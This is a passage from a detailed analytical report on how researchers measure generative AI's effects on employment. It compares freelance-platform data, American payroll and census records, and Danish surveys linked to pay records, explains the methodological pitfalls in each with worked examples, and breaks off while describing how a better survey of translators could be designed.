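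| Liu and colleagues | A leading platform, September 2021 to August 2023 | Job postings | Submarkets more and less related to language models | About −20% |
| Siddiq and Zhang | Upwork, January 2021 to March 2026 | Contracts per freelancer | Most exposed with unexposed fields | −7.0% |

Postings, contracts and earnings can fall by very different amounts in the same market. Suppose that clients post 1,000 writing jobs a month, hire someone for 500 of them and pay an average of $200 per contract. After ChatGPT's release, they post only 790 jobs, but most of the missing postings would never have led to a contract, so they still hire for 490 and pay an average of $194. Postings have fallen by 21%, contracts by 2% and writers' total earnings by 5%.

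The comparison groups differ too. Demirci and colleagues compared writing and coding with work that AI could do little of, while Hui and colleagues compared writers with everyone outside writing and image work, which probably includes programmers. If ChatGPT also took some work from people in the comparison group, the difference between the groups will be smaller than its full effect on writers.

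The well-known 2% figure also understates the fall in jobs. Most freelancers in the Upwork data got no jobs in most months, and a percentage change from zero is undefined. Hui and colleagues therefore converted the number of jobs to an inverse hyperbolic sine scale, which works like a logarithm for large numbers but can also handle zeros. When most of the values are zero, a fall of 0.02 on this scale is not a 2% fall in the number of jobs.

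Hui and colleagues also found that a writer's chance of getting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, which they describe as a drop of about 10% from its previous level. Writers who did get work had 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these results imply that the total number of jobs fell by about 14% (0.90 × 0.953 ≈ 0.86). If the starting point is instead 18%, the whole sample's average chance of working in a month, the fall is about 11%. Both estimates are rough, but they are much closer to the 20% fall in postings than 2% is.

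The 5.2% fall in earnings has a similar problem because it depends on the unit of money. On this scale, the step from earning nothing to earning something is larger in cents than in dollars, and the same data in cents would have produced an estimate of about 11%. Hui and colleagues also tried methods that treat zeros differently and still found losses, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Siddiq and Zhang added one to each freelancer's number of contracts before taking logarithms, which makes a fall from two contracts to one look like a fall from three to two, so their 7.0% estimate is probably too low as well.

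The choice of scale affects whether AI seems to have hurt the best freelancers most. Hui and colleagues found that writers with Upwork's "Top Rated" badge lost 2.4% of their jobs and 8.7% of their earnings on top of the losses of writers without one. Suppose AI reduces everyone's chance of getting work by a tenth. A top freelancer who used to work in half of all months now works in 45% of them, a loss of 5 percentage points. Someone who used to work in a tenth of all months loses only 1 point. On a scale dominated by months with no work, the top freelancer seems to have lost far more, although both lost the same proportion. The results show that a good record didn't protect writers, but they don't show that it made things worse.

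### How the comparisons can go wrong

Hui and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may also have affected their comparison group, and they argue that the true effect on writers is therefore at least as large as their estimate. That holds if AI harmed the comparison group. In the invented example, writers' earnings fell by 7% and other freelancers' by 2%, which gives an estimated effect of −5 points. If AI caused half of the other freelancers' loss, they would have lost only 1% without it, and the true effect on writers would be −6 points.

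But AI may have helped some of the comparison group, as Qiao and colleagues found for web developers. Suppose the other freelancers would have lost 5% without AI but lost only 2% because it made them more productive. Writers would then have lost 5% without AI too, and AI would account for only 2 points of their 7% loss. DALL-E 2 and Midjourney could do very little for programmers or accountants in 2022, so the results for image generators provide a cleaner comparison. Hui and colleagues got nearly the same estimates from it, which suggests that the problem did not greatly distort their results for writers.

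Freelancers who change fields also make the comparison less reliable. Siddiq and Zhang assigned each freelancer to the field on her profile in March 2026, so a translator who retrained as a data analyst in 2024 would count as a data analyst even for the years when she was translating. They argue that this makes their estimate too small, because people harmed by AI end up in the comparison group. However, Liu and colleagues found that highly rated freelancers were the most likely to move into programming. If the strongest translators have left, those who remain may be people whose work would have declined more than average even without AI, which would make the estimate too large.

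Counting postings avoids this problem because a translation job is counted the same way whoever wins it. A fall in postings also reveals jobs that clients never offered, which harm surveys miss. But a posting is only a request, and it may lead to a year of work, a single afternoon or nothing.

Work can also leave the platform without disappearing, for example when a client starts paying a freelancer directly. This happened before ChatGPT too, so it distorts the estimates only if it increased more among writers than among other freelancers. Hui and colleagues could not see work outside Upwork, but they cite earlier research by Horton, which found that few freelancers use several platforms at once and that hiring online is not a close substitute for hiring offline.

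Hui and colleagues collected freelancer profiles in April 2023, and Siddiq and Zhang in March 2026, so both datasets omit anyone who had closed their account by then. If a writer lost all her clients and deleted her profile, her entire history is missing. Trade association surveys have the same gap when members who lose their work stop paying for membership. The gap may be large for translators, since Qiao and colleagues found that experienced translators seemed more likely than less experienced ones to leave the market after ChatGPT's release.

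Siddiq and Zhang's sample also leaves out newcomers, because it includes only freelancers who had started at least one contract in 2022. Someone who joined Upwork in 2024 hoping to work as a translator and never got a job would not be counted.

The people who work on these platforms also differ considerably from those who answer most harm surveys. Only 16% of the freelancers in Hui and colleagues' ChatGPT sample were in the United States, and 92% of those on the platform Liu and colleagues studied came from developing economies. They mostly do short jobs with a clear result, such as a product description or a translated web page, which are among the easiest to give to a chatbot. Hui and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to ordinary employment, where people have longer contracts and a mixture of tasks. The estimates may not apply to many self-employed professionals either.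 For example, a British literary translator who gets all her commissions from publishers would not appear in these data.

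## What payroll and government records show

Payroll and government records cover employees, who are mostly absent from freelance platform data. Several groups of economists have found no sign of displacement across the whole economy in American records, but fewer people in their early twenties now work in the occupations most exposed to AI. The economists disagree about how much of that fall AI caused.

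### How Brynjolfsson and colleagues arrived at 19%

The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP. It covers a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers matched job titles to occupations, ranked the occupations by the 2023 exposure scores and split them into five groups, or quintiles.

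Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew more slowly in the most exposed quintile, by about 4%, but this does not suggest widespread job losses.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

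The 19% is therefore not the share of young workers who lost a job. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the comparison group, so it overstates the shortfall if some of that growth consists of young people who couldn't find exposed jobs. For every 100 young workers employed in November 2022, about 57 had jobs in the two most exposed quintiles and 43 had less exposed jobs. By June 2026, there were about 51 and 47. Suppose AI only moved young people from one group to the other, and both groups would otherwise have shrunk at the same rate. Then about 56 would have had exposed jobs without AI, and the true shortfall would be 9%. This is an extreme case, since it assumes that AI didn't reduce the total number of jobs held by young people.

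### What changed between 2025 and 2026

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* reported a relative decline of 13% in its first edition, in August 2025, and 16% in its November edition (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). The figure is now 19%, but it isn't comparable with the earlier two. Those came from a regression that compared exposed and less exposed jobs while adjusting for whatever affected each firm as a whole, whereas the 19% is the simple comparison described above. By that comparison, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in eleven months.

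Between editions, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also improved how they match job titles to occupations and fill in missing ones (about 30% of the sample has no job title). The simple comparison stayed much the same, but the estimates that adjust for firms were sensitive to the changes. Those estimates had been the best evidence against the alternative explanation that young people in exposed jobs happened to work for firms that were struggling anyway.

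Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed quintile fell by 13.2 percentage points relative to the least exposed quintile in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, it fell by only 2.2 points, too little to rule out no change. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ most for education, health care and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey.

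ADP's sample contains few firms with fewer than ten employees and a larger share of workers in exposed occupations than the country as a whole. The 19% is good evidence of a problem for young office workers at larger firms, but it can't be generalized to all young Americans.

### Fewer people starting jobs

The number of young workers at a firm can fall because more of them leave or because fewer are hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that since 2022 young workers have become less likely to leave their employers in both exposed and less exposed occupations, so departures can't explain the employment gap between the two groups. Hiring can explain it, because it slowed more in exposed occupations.

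Two researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reached a similar conclusion with the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households. It is a survey too, but it asks whether people are working rather than what caused a loss. Atkinson and Yamco, in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, looked at people aged 20 to 24 and at three ways their employment could have fallen:

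- **Layoffs.** Young workers in the most exposed third of occupations did not become more likely to move from a job into unemployment.
- **Longer unemployment.** Their chance of finding work once unemployed fell, but so did everyone else's, by similar amounts.
- **Fewer people entering work.** People who join the labour force, such as new graduates, either find a job in their first month or become unemployed. Among young entrants, the rate of finding a highly exposed job fell by more than three percentage points after November 2023, while the rate for the least exposed jobs held steady.

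The third explains most of the fall. The fall has only a small effect on the national economy, though. The share of employed young workers who were in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Young workers make up about 9% of the labour force, so this decline could have added at most 0.1 percentage points to the national unemployment rate (0.9 × 0.09 ≈ 0.08).

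In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) found the same pattern in government records that link employees to employers. In the most exposed industries, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the young workforce had shrunk. An employer that has 100 young workers and hires 40 a year has a hiring rate of 40%. If it later has 88 and hires 35, the rate is still about 40%.

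There is also at least one sign of layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment claims in which Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence that exposed workers with degrees had been losing their jobs at higher rates.

### Why harm surveys miss a hiring slowdown

A hiring slowdown resembles Clara's retirement in the earlier example, when the translation agency bought less human work but nobody lost a job. Dixon asked whether people had lost a job due to AI since 2023. Someone who wanted to be a programmer but now works in a shop would correctly answer no, and Gallup would not have counted them as laid off. The surveys' figures of 3% and 1% are therefore compatible with a large fall in hiring, or an even larger one.

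Surveying graduates about their job searches would reach some of these people. Iscenko and Curto Millet, two economists at Google, mention surveys in which a majority of recent graduates believed AI was reducing entry-level jobs in their field. But a rejected applicant knows even less about the cause than a translator whose client has stopped getting in touch, because she has never seen how the employer does the work.

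Official unemployment figures have a similar gap. The Current Population Survey records an unemployed person's most recent occupation, not the one she is looking for. Atkinson and Yamco give the example of a computer science graduate who never finds a programming job. If she had last worked as a waitress, the survey would count her as an unemployed waitress, and unemployment among programmers would not rise.

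*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring exposure by college major, based on how exposed the jobs were that graduates in each major used to take. A computer science graduate therefore counts as exposed even if she never works with computers. Among the most exposed new graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, according to the Census Bureau's summary of the paper. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors.

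That helps explain why Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in pay. If the computer science graduate works in a shop, she earns less than she would have as a programmer, but programmers' salaries stay the same.

### Interest rates and over-hiring

Comparing occupations more and less exposed to AI measures its effect only if nothing else affected the two groups differently. Several other things may have done so in 2022.

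In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet responded to the first edition of the ADP study. They work for a company that sells AI, but their arguments rest on public events and 238 million job advertisements. Their main objection was timing. Among software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of the fall in young people's employment had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had only started letting other companies build ChatGPT's model into their software that March, and did not release a business version of ChatGPT until August. Employers could hardly have reorganised so much work so quickly.

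Job advertisements for the most exposed occupations had also peaked in March or April 2022, more than half a year before ChatGPT was released. Iscenko and Curto Millet attribute the decline to the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases, which began in March 2022. They consider information, finance, and professional and technical services especially sensitive to borrowing costs. These sectors employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed.

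They also explain why a general hiring freeze would seem to hurt only the young. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and nobody is hired or dismissed for a year, the 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Every other age group stays the same size because younger workers move into it as older ones move out.

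This is a strong argument against reading the age pattern as proof that AI replaces beginners in particular. It does not show what caused the freeze, because a freeze caused by AI would shrink the group in the same way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where exposed and less exposed occupations differ less in how much they depend on new recruits.

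Another possible cause is that technology companies were correcting for over-hiring during the pandemic. According to *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank, technology employment expanded sharply in the early 2020s and has softened since. A tax change in 2022 also made software developers more expensive to employ by requiring American companies to spread the deduction for their salaries over five years. Both explanations would apply mainly to technology, but the gap hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, and it is only slightly smaller when they leave out technology firms.

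### The Stanford replies on interest rates and timing

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation using Zens and colleagues' estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to rates. Exposed occupations were less sensitive to rates on average, since the most sensitive ones include construction. Adjusting for this sensitivity left the gap almost unchanged.

Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same research by Zens and colleagues for the opposite conclusion, because it found that interest rate changes hit workers in easily automated tasks harder. The research doesn't settle the question either way, because its estimates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may not describe how software companies reacted in 2022. Using a different method, Tucker estimated that interest rates could account for up to a quarter of the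 relative decline in young people's employment by mid-2025, which would leave at least three-quarters to AI and all other causes.

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), published in February, the Stanford researchers reported that the decline became statistically significant only in 2024 once they adjusted for changes at each firm. They conceded that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. A later start fits an AI explanation better, since by 2024 businesses had tools they could build into their work. However, this timing depends on the same adjustment for firms, which later proved sensitive to changes in the data.

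The gap has also kept widening while interest rates have stabilised and fallen. "Whatever it is, it's not going away," Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026). This timing is a good reason to doubt that the 2022 rate rises are the main explanation for the gap in 2025 and 2026. It is not by itself a reason to attribute the gap to AI, because hiring has remained slow across the economy, and slow hiring hurts people who don't yet have a job.

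### Unemployment claims before ChatGPT

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses state records of unemployment insurance, the benefit for Americans who have lost a job, to estimate how likely workers in each of 22 broad occupational groups were to be claiming it. In the groups most exposed to AI, this risk began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. If AI had caused the rise, the risk should have kept rising as more employers adopted AI.

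They also found that when they left interest rates out of their model, exposed workers' risk of unemployment seemed to rise substantially after ChatGPT came out. The extra effect was no longer significant once they included rates. The change in interest rates and ChatGPT's release came only eight months apart, so a study that treats November 2022 as the start of AI's effects can easily confuse the two.

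Despite the word "deteriorated" in the title, some of the rise in risk may have been a return to normal. Risk rose from an unusually low point after the pandemic to a level comparable to the one before it. Unemployment claims also leave out most people who have never had a job, so if AI mainly reduces hiring, claims could stay flat while graduates struggle to find work.

Frank and colleagues also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had at the same stage, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT was released. The same graduates were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, which suggests a problem wider than AI. These findings are the best evidence that AI did not start the decline. But the job records end in December 2024, so they don't show what caused the further decline in 2025 and 2026.

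Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that employment in the occupations most and least exposed to AI was already diverging before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed quintile rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Since mid-2020, this relative employment has fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall, complete by November 2022, only reversed the pandemic gain. A return to normal can't explain the remaining 17 points, which took relative employment well below its earlier level.

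### Education is harder to separate from AI

Exposed jobs are mostly jobs for graduates. In every occupation in the least exposed quintile, no more than 35% of workers hold degrees. Comparing exposed and less exposed occupations therefore partly means comparing graduates and non-graduates, and graduates may have had problems of their own, such as a poorer education during the pandemic.

The table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for other differences between occupations. It covers workers aged 22 to 25 at firms that were in the data from 2018. The ranges follow from the published standard errors.

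| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 points | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education halves the estimated gap and makes the estimate too imprecise to rule out zero. Frank and colleagues take this as a sign that the whole market for new graduates has weakened. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the adjustment may remove some of AI's own effect, because AI is best at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach. Both could be right, and nobody can tell from these data how much of the half removed by the adjustment is due to AI.

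Two other results are hard to explain by education alone. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed. The declines are also largest where people mostly use the chatbot Claude to complete tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on this measure of automation (a typical difference between occupations). Displacement would produce that pattern, but it is less obvious why a weak job market for graduates would.

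AI probably explains some of the gap that has opened since 2024, but little of the decline in 2022 and early 2023. Even the later gap could have a different cause. In earlier work, Meng and Chen found similar relative declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, long before generative AI.

### Studies that found no effect

Most researchers who compare whole occupations, rather than young workers, find no clear effect of AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Chandar, one of the Stanford researchers, found no systematic difference in employment between more and less exposed occupations in the Current Population Survey. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, has repeatedly made a similar comparison, and in 2025 Gimbel and colleagues at the lab found no discernible break in employment trends since ChatGPT's release. Meng and Chen list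 the lab's 2026 work among the studies that still find no clear relative decline.

"No clear decline" can mean that employment did not fall or that the data are too imprecise to detect a fall. Meng and Chen tried to estimate how much displacement is consistent with these results. In the surveys they use, workers report saving about 36 minutes for every 100 minutes of AI use. If employers cut staff by the full amount of time saved, employment would fall by about 0.36% for each 1% of working time spent with AI. When Meng and Chen re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison, they could not rule out a fall of up to 0.39%.

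The comparison is therefore compatible with no displacement, and also with employers having cut employment by the full amount of time AI saves. Workers report that AI saves them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours, which is equivalent to 2.2 to 3.5 million jobs among roughly 160 million employed Americans. The calculation depends on several assumptions, including that AI use rises in proportion to exposure, but it shows why a null result is not very reassuring.

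Frank and colleagues cite an American study that linked each occupation's use of generative AI to government records and found small wage increases for exposed workers, with no decline in employment or job openings. They also report that Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study found no measurable effect on earnings.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when they thought AI use at work might finally be common enough for its effects to show. Unemployment had not risen significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either. EPI also concludes that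 AI exposure does not seem to be driving the weak job market for young graduates.

This may be consistent with the 5-point fall in employment that Orr and colleagues found, because their figure covers only the most exposed majors and the effect would be much smaller among all graduates. Graduates who take jobs in shops also count as employed, so unemployment can stay flat even when they earn much less than they had hoped.

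### What the records leave out

The self-employed are the biggest omission from these records for a debate that began with translators and illustrators. ADP's data cover employees, and freelancers usually can't claim unemployment insurance. Slator, a news site for the language industry, reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 78,300 translator and interpreter jobs in 2023. About 32% of these workers (about 25,000 people) were self-employed, and the Bureau's occupational guide did not include their earnings.

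The records can also miss harm to employees. ADP's pay data cover base salaries but not bonuses, overtime or commissions. If a chatbot takes half the sales that earned a salesperson commission but her salary stays the same, her loss won't appear in the data. Changes in tasks are just as hard to see. If the translation agency had Clara correct machine drafts all day but kept her job title and salary the same, the records would show no change, even if she hated the new work.

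Payroll data can also overstate displacement. When the agency dismissed Clara and then hired her back as a freelancer, its payroll shrank even though she worked the same hours. Work can also move to firms outside the sample. This particularly concerns Brynjolfsson and colleagues because ADP's sample contains few of the small new businesses that Americans have been founding in large numbers.

Payroll records also don't include the reasons for hiring decisions. They show that an employer hired 20 programmers instead of 30, but not whether a manager had bought AI software, lost a customer or decided to wait for lower interest rates. Most researchers infer the reason from exposure scores, but a few have looked at which employers adopt AI. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that firms advertising jobs for people to introduce generative AI hired fewer junior workers from 2023, relative to other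 firms. But firms that adopt AI may also differ in other ways. In the same data, junior employment had already begun to lag behind senior employment in mid-2022.

Tax returns could help with the self-employed, because they record income regardless of who the clients are. None of the payroll and government studies described here uses them to follow self-employed translators, illustrators or writers after ChatGPT's release. Some tax authorities' data would allow a rough version of such a study. Destatis, the German statistics office, publishes freelancers' average income by profession, such as €130,462 for lawyers and €74,720 for people in data processing.

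Even these averages could miss losses, because the table covers only people who earn more from freelancing than from employment, business or farming. Suppose three freelance translators earn €20,000, €30,000 and €40,000, an average of €30,000. AI halves the first translator's freelance income to €10,000, so she takes a part-time job that pays €15,000. She now earns more from employment than from freelancing and drops out of the table. The average rises to €35,000, although none of the three earns more from translating.

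## What is learned when workers' answers are joined to their pay records

Harm surveys collect workers' explanations but don't check them against payroll records, which list pay without explanations. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers about AI chatbots and matched each person's answers with their monthly pay and hours.

The researchers invited 115,000 employees in 11 highly exposed occupations to the second survey round, in late 2024, and 30,411 replied. After they removed incomplete replies and people who had left these occupations, 24,796 respondents remained (22% of those invited), at about 7,000 workplaces. The respondents were about three years older on average than those invited, but similar in sex and earnings. Randomly assigned prizes raised the response rate but barely changed the answers about chatbot use, so non-response bias was probably small, at least for those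 answers. The pay records run to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

### What workers answered and what they earned

Respondents were asked, "Have AI chatbots affected how much you earn today?" They could answer that they earned more, earned less, or that chatbots had made no difference. Of those who had used a chatbot at work, 97.7% reported no difference, as did 99.5% of those who had not. About 340 users and 50 non-users reported an effect. Among users, the reported gains slightly outweighed the losses. Journalists were the main exception, with an average reported loss of about 0.2%.

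In late 2024, chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-users whose employers did not. Pay records for the same people over time showed that these users had already earned that much more before ChatGPT's release, and that the gap did not change significantly afterward. Pay from late 2024 alone could not have distinguished this existing gap from an effect of chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects above 2%, in either direction, on users' earnings and hours. They found no effect even among people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day.

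Estimates for single occupations are less precise, so a moderate loss among journalists, for example, could have gone undetected. In an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) used records up to June 2024. They ruled out average effects above 1%, but for single occupations they could generally rule out only changes above 6%.

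### What the agreement shows

The workers' answers match their pay records, which is evidence against the common suspicion that people will blame AI whenever a survey mentions it. The Danish survey was openly about AI, and its prompted question offered AI as the only cause and had no "don't know" option. Almost everyone still said that chatbots had not affected their pay.

The result also gives a rough idea of how often people report an effect by mistake. Even if every non-user who reported an effect was wrong, the false-positive rate among non-users was only 0.5%. If Dixon's American respondents made mistakes at that rate, about 2.5% had actually lost a job to AI, compared with the 3% who said they had. But Dixon's online panel may have answered less carefully than Danes picked at random by a statistics office.

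The agreement does not show that workers can judge the size of a real loss, because there was hardly any loss to judge. Workers who correctly report no effect may still misjudge a large loss. The best test would compare the estimates of the roughly 390 people who reported an effect with their own pay records, but Humlum and Vestergaard do not make this comparison.

Such a test looks feasible. One person's record would be weak evidence, because the standard deviation of pay changes among similar Danish workers was about 30 percentage points over these two years. But if 100 people reported losses averaging 10%, the margin of error on their average pay change would be about 6 points, small enough to distinguish a 10% loss from none.

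The answers also make large losses for a few people unlikely, at least among those who took part, because only 2.3% of users reported any effect. The pay records alone could not rule out such losses. If 4 in every 100 users had lost half their pay, average pay would have fallen by only 2%, which the records could easily miss.

But the sample left out many of the people most likely to have lost work. The researchers drew it from employment records for June 2024, so a journalist who had lost her job in 2023 and become a shop assistant would not have received an invitation. They also excluded 3,486 people who replied but no longer worked in any of the 11 occupations. Some had probably changed jobs by choice, and others had outdated job codes in the records, but a harm survey would still need to include them.

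The 11 occupations did not include translators or illustrators, and the pay register covers only employees. Employers seldom cut the salaries of staff they keep, but a client can offer a freelancer less for the next commission. In the British CREAATIF survey, freelancers were twice as likely as employees to report lower pay. The Danish result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that 43% of British translators said AI had reduced the value of their income.

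### Employers that encouraged chatbots

As in American payroll data, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell in several of the exposed Danish occupations, including software development, customer support, legal work and marketing. Most American researchers had to infer AI's role from exposure scores, but Humlum and Vestergaard could compare workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not.

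They found no difference in total employment growth between workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that did not, and could rule out effects above 2%. They also found that the share of young workers did not fall more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, and could rule out effects above a third of a percentage point. Across the 11 occupations, that share was about 8% in October 2022 and fell by about 0.6 percentage points over the next two years. Since about 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, this encouragement could explain at most about 0.14 points of the fall (0.43 × 0.33), or less than a quarter of it.

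The researchers also used the records to follow everyone who had worked at these workplaces before ChatGPT was released, including people who later left. Their hours changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at workplaces that didn't. This partly makes up for the fact that the survey didn't reach people who had lost their jobs.

However, the comparison is of more chatbot use with less, rather than with none. Even at workplaces that did not encourage chatbot use, provide a company chatbot or offer training, about 41% of workers had used a chatbot for work.

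*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a newer Danish study, used an official survey to identify firms that first reported using AI in 2023. It measured how far each firm's employment later departed from its 2021–2022 growth path. Relative to firms that reported no AI use, the adopters' employment was about 6% below that path after two years and 11% below it by late 2025. The adopters hired fewer people rather than losing more, and their wages did not change. Their employment was about 25% below its path in occupations exposed to AI, compared with 7% in other occupations.

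A firm that is 11% below its path may still have grown. Suppose a firm grew from 50 people to 60 over 2021 and 2022. If it kept adding five people a year, it would have 75 by the end of 2025. With 67, it would be 11% below its path but larger than when it adopted AI. Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the slowdown, because a firm may decide to adopt AI and to grow more slowly as part of the same plan.

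The two Danish studies conflict less than they seem to. The slowdown came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent workers, while larger adopters stayed on their earlier trend. Humlum and Vestergaard sampled workers rather than firms, so large workplaces probably count for more in their estimates. Bonin and colleagues also have another year of data, although a gap of about 6% had already opened when Humlum and Vestergaard's records ended. Together, the studies provide good evidence that AI had not changed Danish employees' pay, but they leave more doubt about its effect on hiring.

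The slowdown was too small to show up in total Danish employment. According to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the Danish central bank, said this suggested that the people AI-adopting firms would otherwise have hired had found jobs elsewhere. If she is right, a harm survey would probably miss the slowdown too.

### The missing intercept

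Comparing users with non-users cannot detect an effect that both groups share. Humlum and Vestergaard call this the "missing intercept". Suppose companies start writing their own advertisements with chatbots, and marketing agencies respond by cutting everyone's pay by 5%. Pay falls by the same percentage for employees who use chatbots and those who don't, so a researcher who only compares the two groups will find no effect.

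If *a* is the effect on non-users, *d* is the difference between users and non-users, and *s* is the share of workers who use chatbots, then

average effect = a + s × d.

About 60% of the Danish respondents had used chatbots at work, so *s* is 0.6. The pay comparison shows that *d* is close to zero, so the average effect is about equal to *a*, which the comparison does not measure. The comparison could also miss a hiring freeze if employers stopped recruiting because they expected AI to improve, whether or not they had adopted it.

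Humlum and Vestergaard argue that the missing intercept is small, partly because the 11 occupations kept a stable share, about 20%, of all hours worked and all pay in Denmark. A loss common to all 11 should have reduced that share. This is good evidence against a large loss, but a 1% fall in the occupations' hours would lower their share only from 20% to about 19.8%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The share could also have stayed level despite a loss if it would have grown without AI.

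The researchers also use an economic model in which chatbots change what a firm produces only when its own workers use them. Non-users can then lose out only if users' output, pay or employment changes, for example because users' firms take customers from other firms. Since they found almost no change for users or for workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, the model implies that non-users were hardly affected either. But the model leaves out customers who use chatbots themselves instead of paying for the work, as in the advertising example. Many translators and illustrators report this kind of loss.

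The remaining evidence comes from the survey. If chatbots had reduced everyone's pay, some non-users should have noticed, but 99.5% reported no effect. This evidence does not depend on comparing users with non-users. It is not conclusive, because people may not notice that their pay would otherwise have risen faster, and those who were never hired could not answer.

All three arguments make a large shared effect on Danish employees' pay by the end of 2024 unlikely. They apply much less to freelancers or to 2026.

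### What workers know that records do not show

The Danish survey found many changes at work that had not affected pay. In all 11 occupations, most chatbot users said the tools saved them time. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate the saving at about 3% of users' working hours, ranging from 0.7% for teachers to 6.1% for marketing professionals. METR's experiments with programmers are a reason to treat such estimates with caution. Of the users who saved time, 85% expected to spend it on other tasks, which could help explain why their recorded hours did not fall.

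Chatbots also created work. About 8% of users had new kinds of tasks even where their employers had not promoted chatbots, compared with about 17% where employers had. Roughly a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI's output or making sure that people used it properly. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot at work, one in ten reported more work because of AI, mostly from dealing with students' use of it. Payroll records would not show this extra work, because the teachers' salaries would be unchanged.

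Workers can also describe their employers' policies. In late 2024, 43% said their employer encouraged chatbot use, 21% said it was allowed and 6% said it was forbidden. Colleagues at the same workplace tended to give the same answer, so these reports are probably reliable.

Surveys can also show which workers use AI for which tasks. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of American workers which tasks they used generative AI for. People used it in many occupations, but for most tasks, fewer than half of the workers who did the task used AI for it. Exposure scores explained only some of the variation in use between tasks and occupations. These scores give everyone in an occupation the same rating, so they cannot distinguish users from non-users who do the same job.

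A survey can distinguish between freelancers' losses that look identical on a tax return. Suppose two translators each worked 1,000 hours last year at £30 an hour. This year the first works 850 hours at the same rate, while the second works 1,000 hours at £25.50. Both incomes fall from £30,000 to £25,500, but if AI is the cause, only the first loss is clearly displacement. A tax return would show no change in income if a translator switched from translating to correcting machine translations and worked longer hours to earn the same amount.

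### Designing a better harm survey

A trade association could design a much better survey of translators with help from a tax authority or national statistics office. The survey should use a probability sample, in which every translator on a list has a known chance of selection. The list should cover everyone who earned money from translation in 2022, before ChatGPT, whether or not they belonged to an association.

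If the office invited 5,000 people and 22% replied, as in Denmark, it would have about 1,100 answers, enough to measure a prevalence of 36% to within about three percentage points, apart from non-response bias. The office should survey the same people every year, including those who have left translation. A translator who became a teacher could then explain why she changed jobs, and her later income would stay in the results. A separate sample of recent graduates from translation courses would reach people who never entered the profession.

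The invitation should describe a survey about freelancers' work and income, without mentioning AI. The questions should come in this order:

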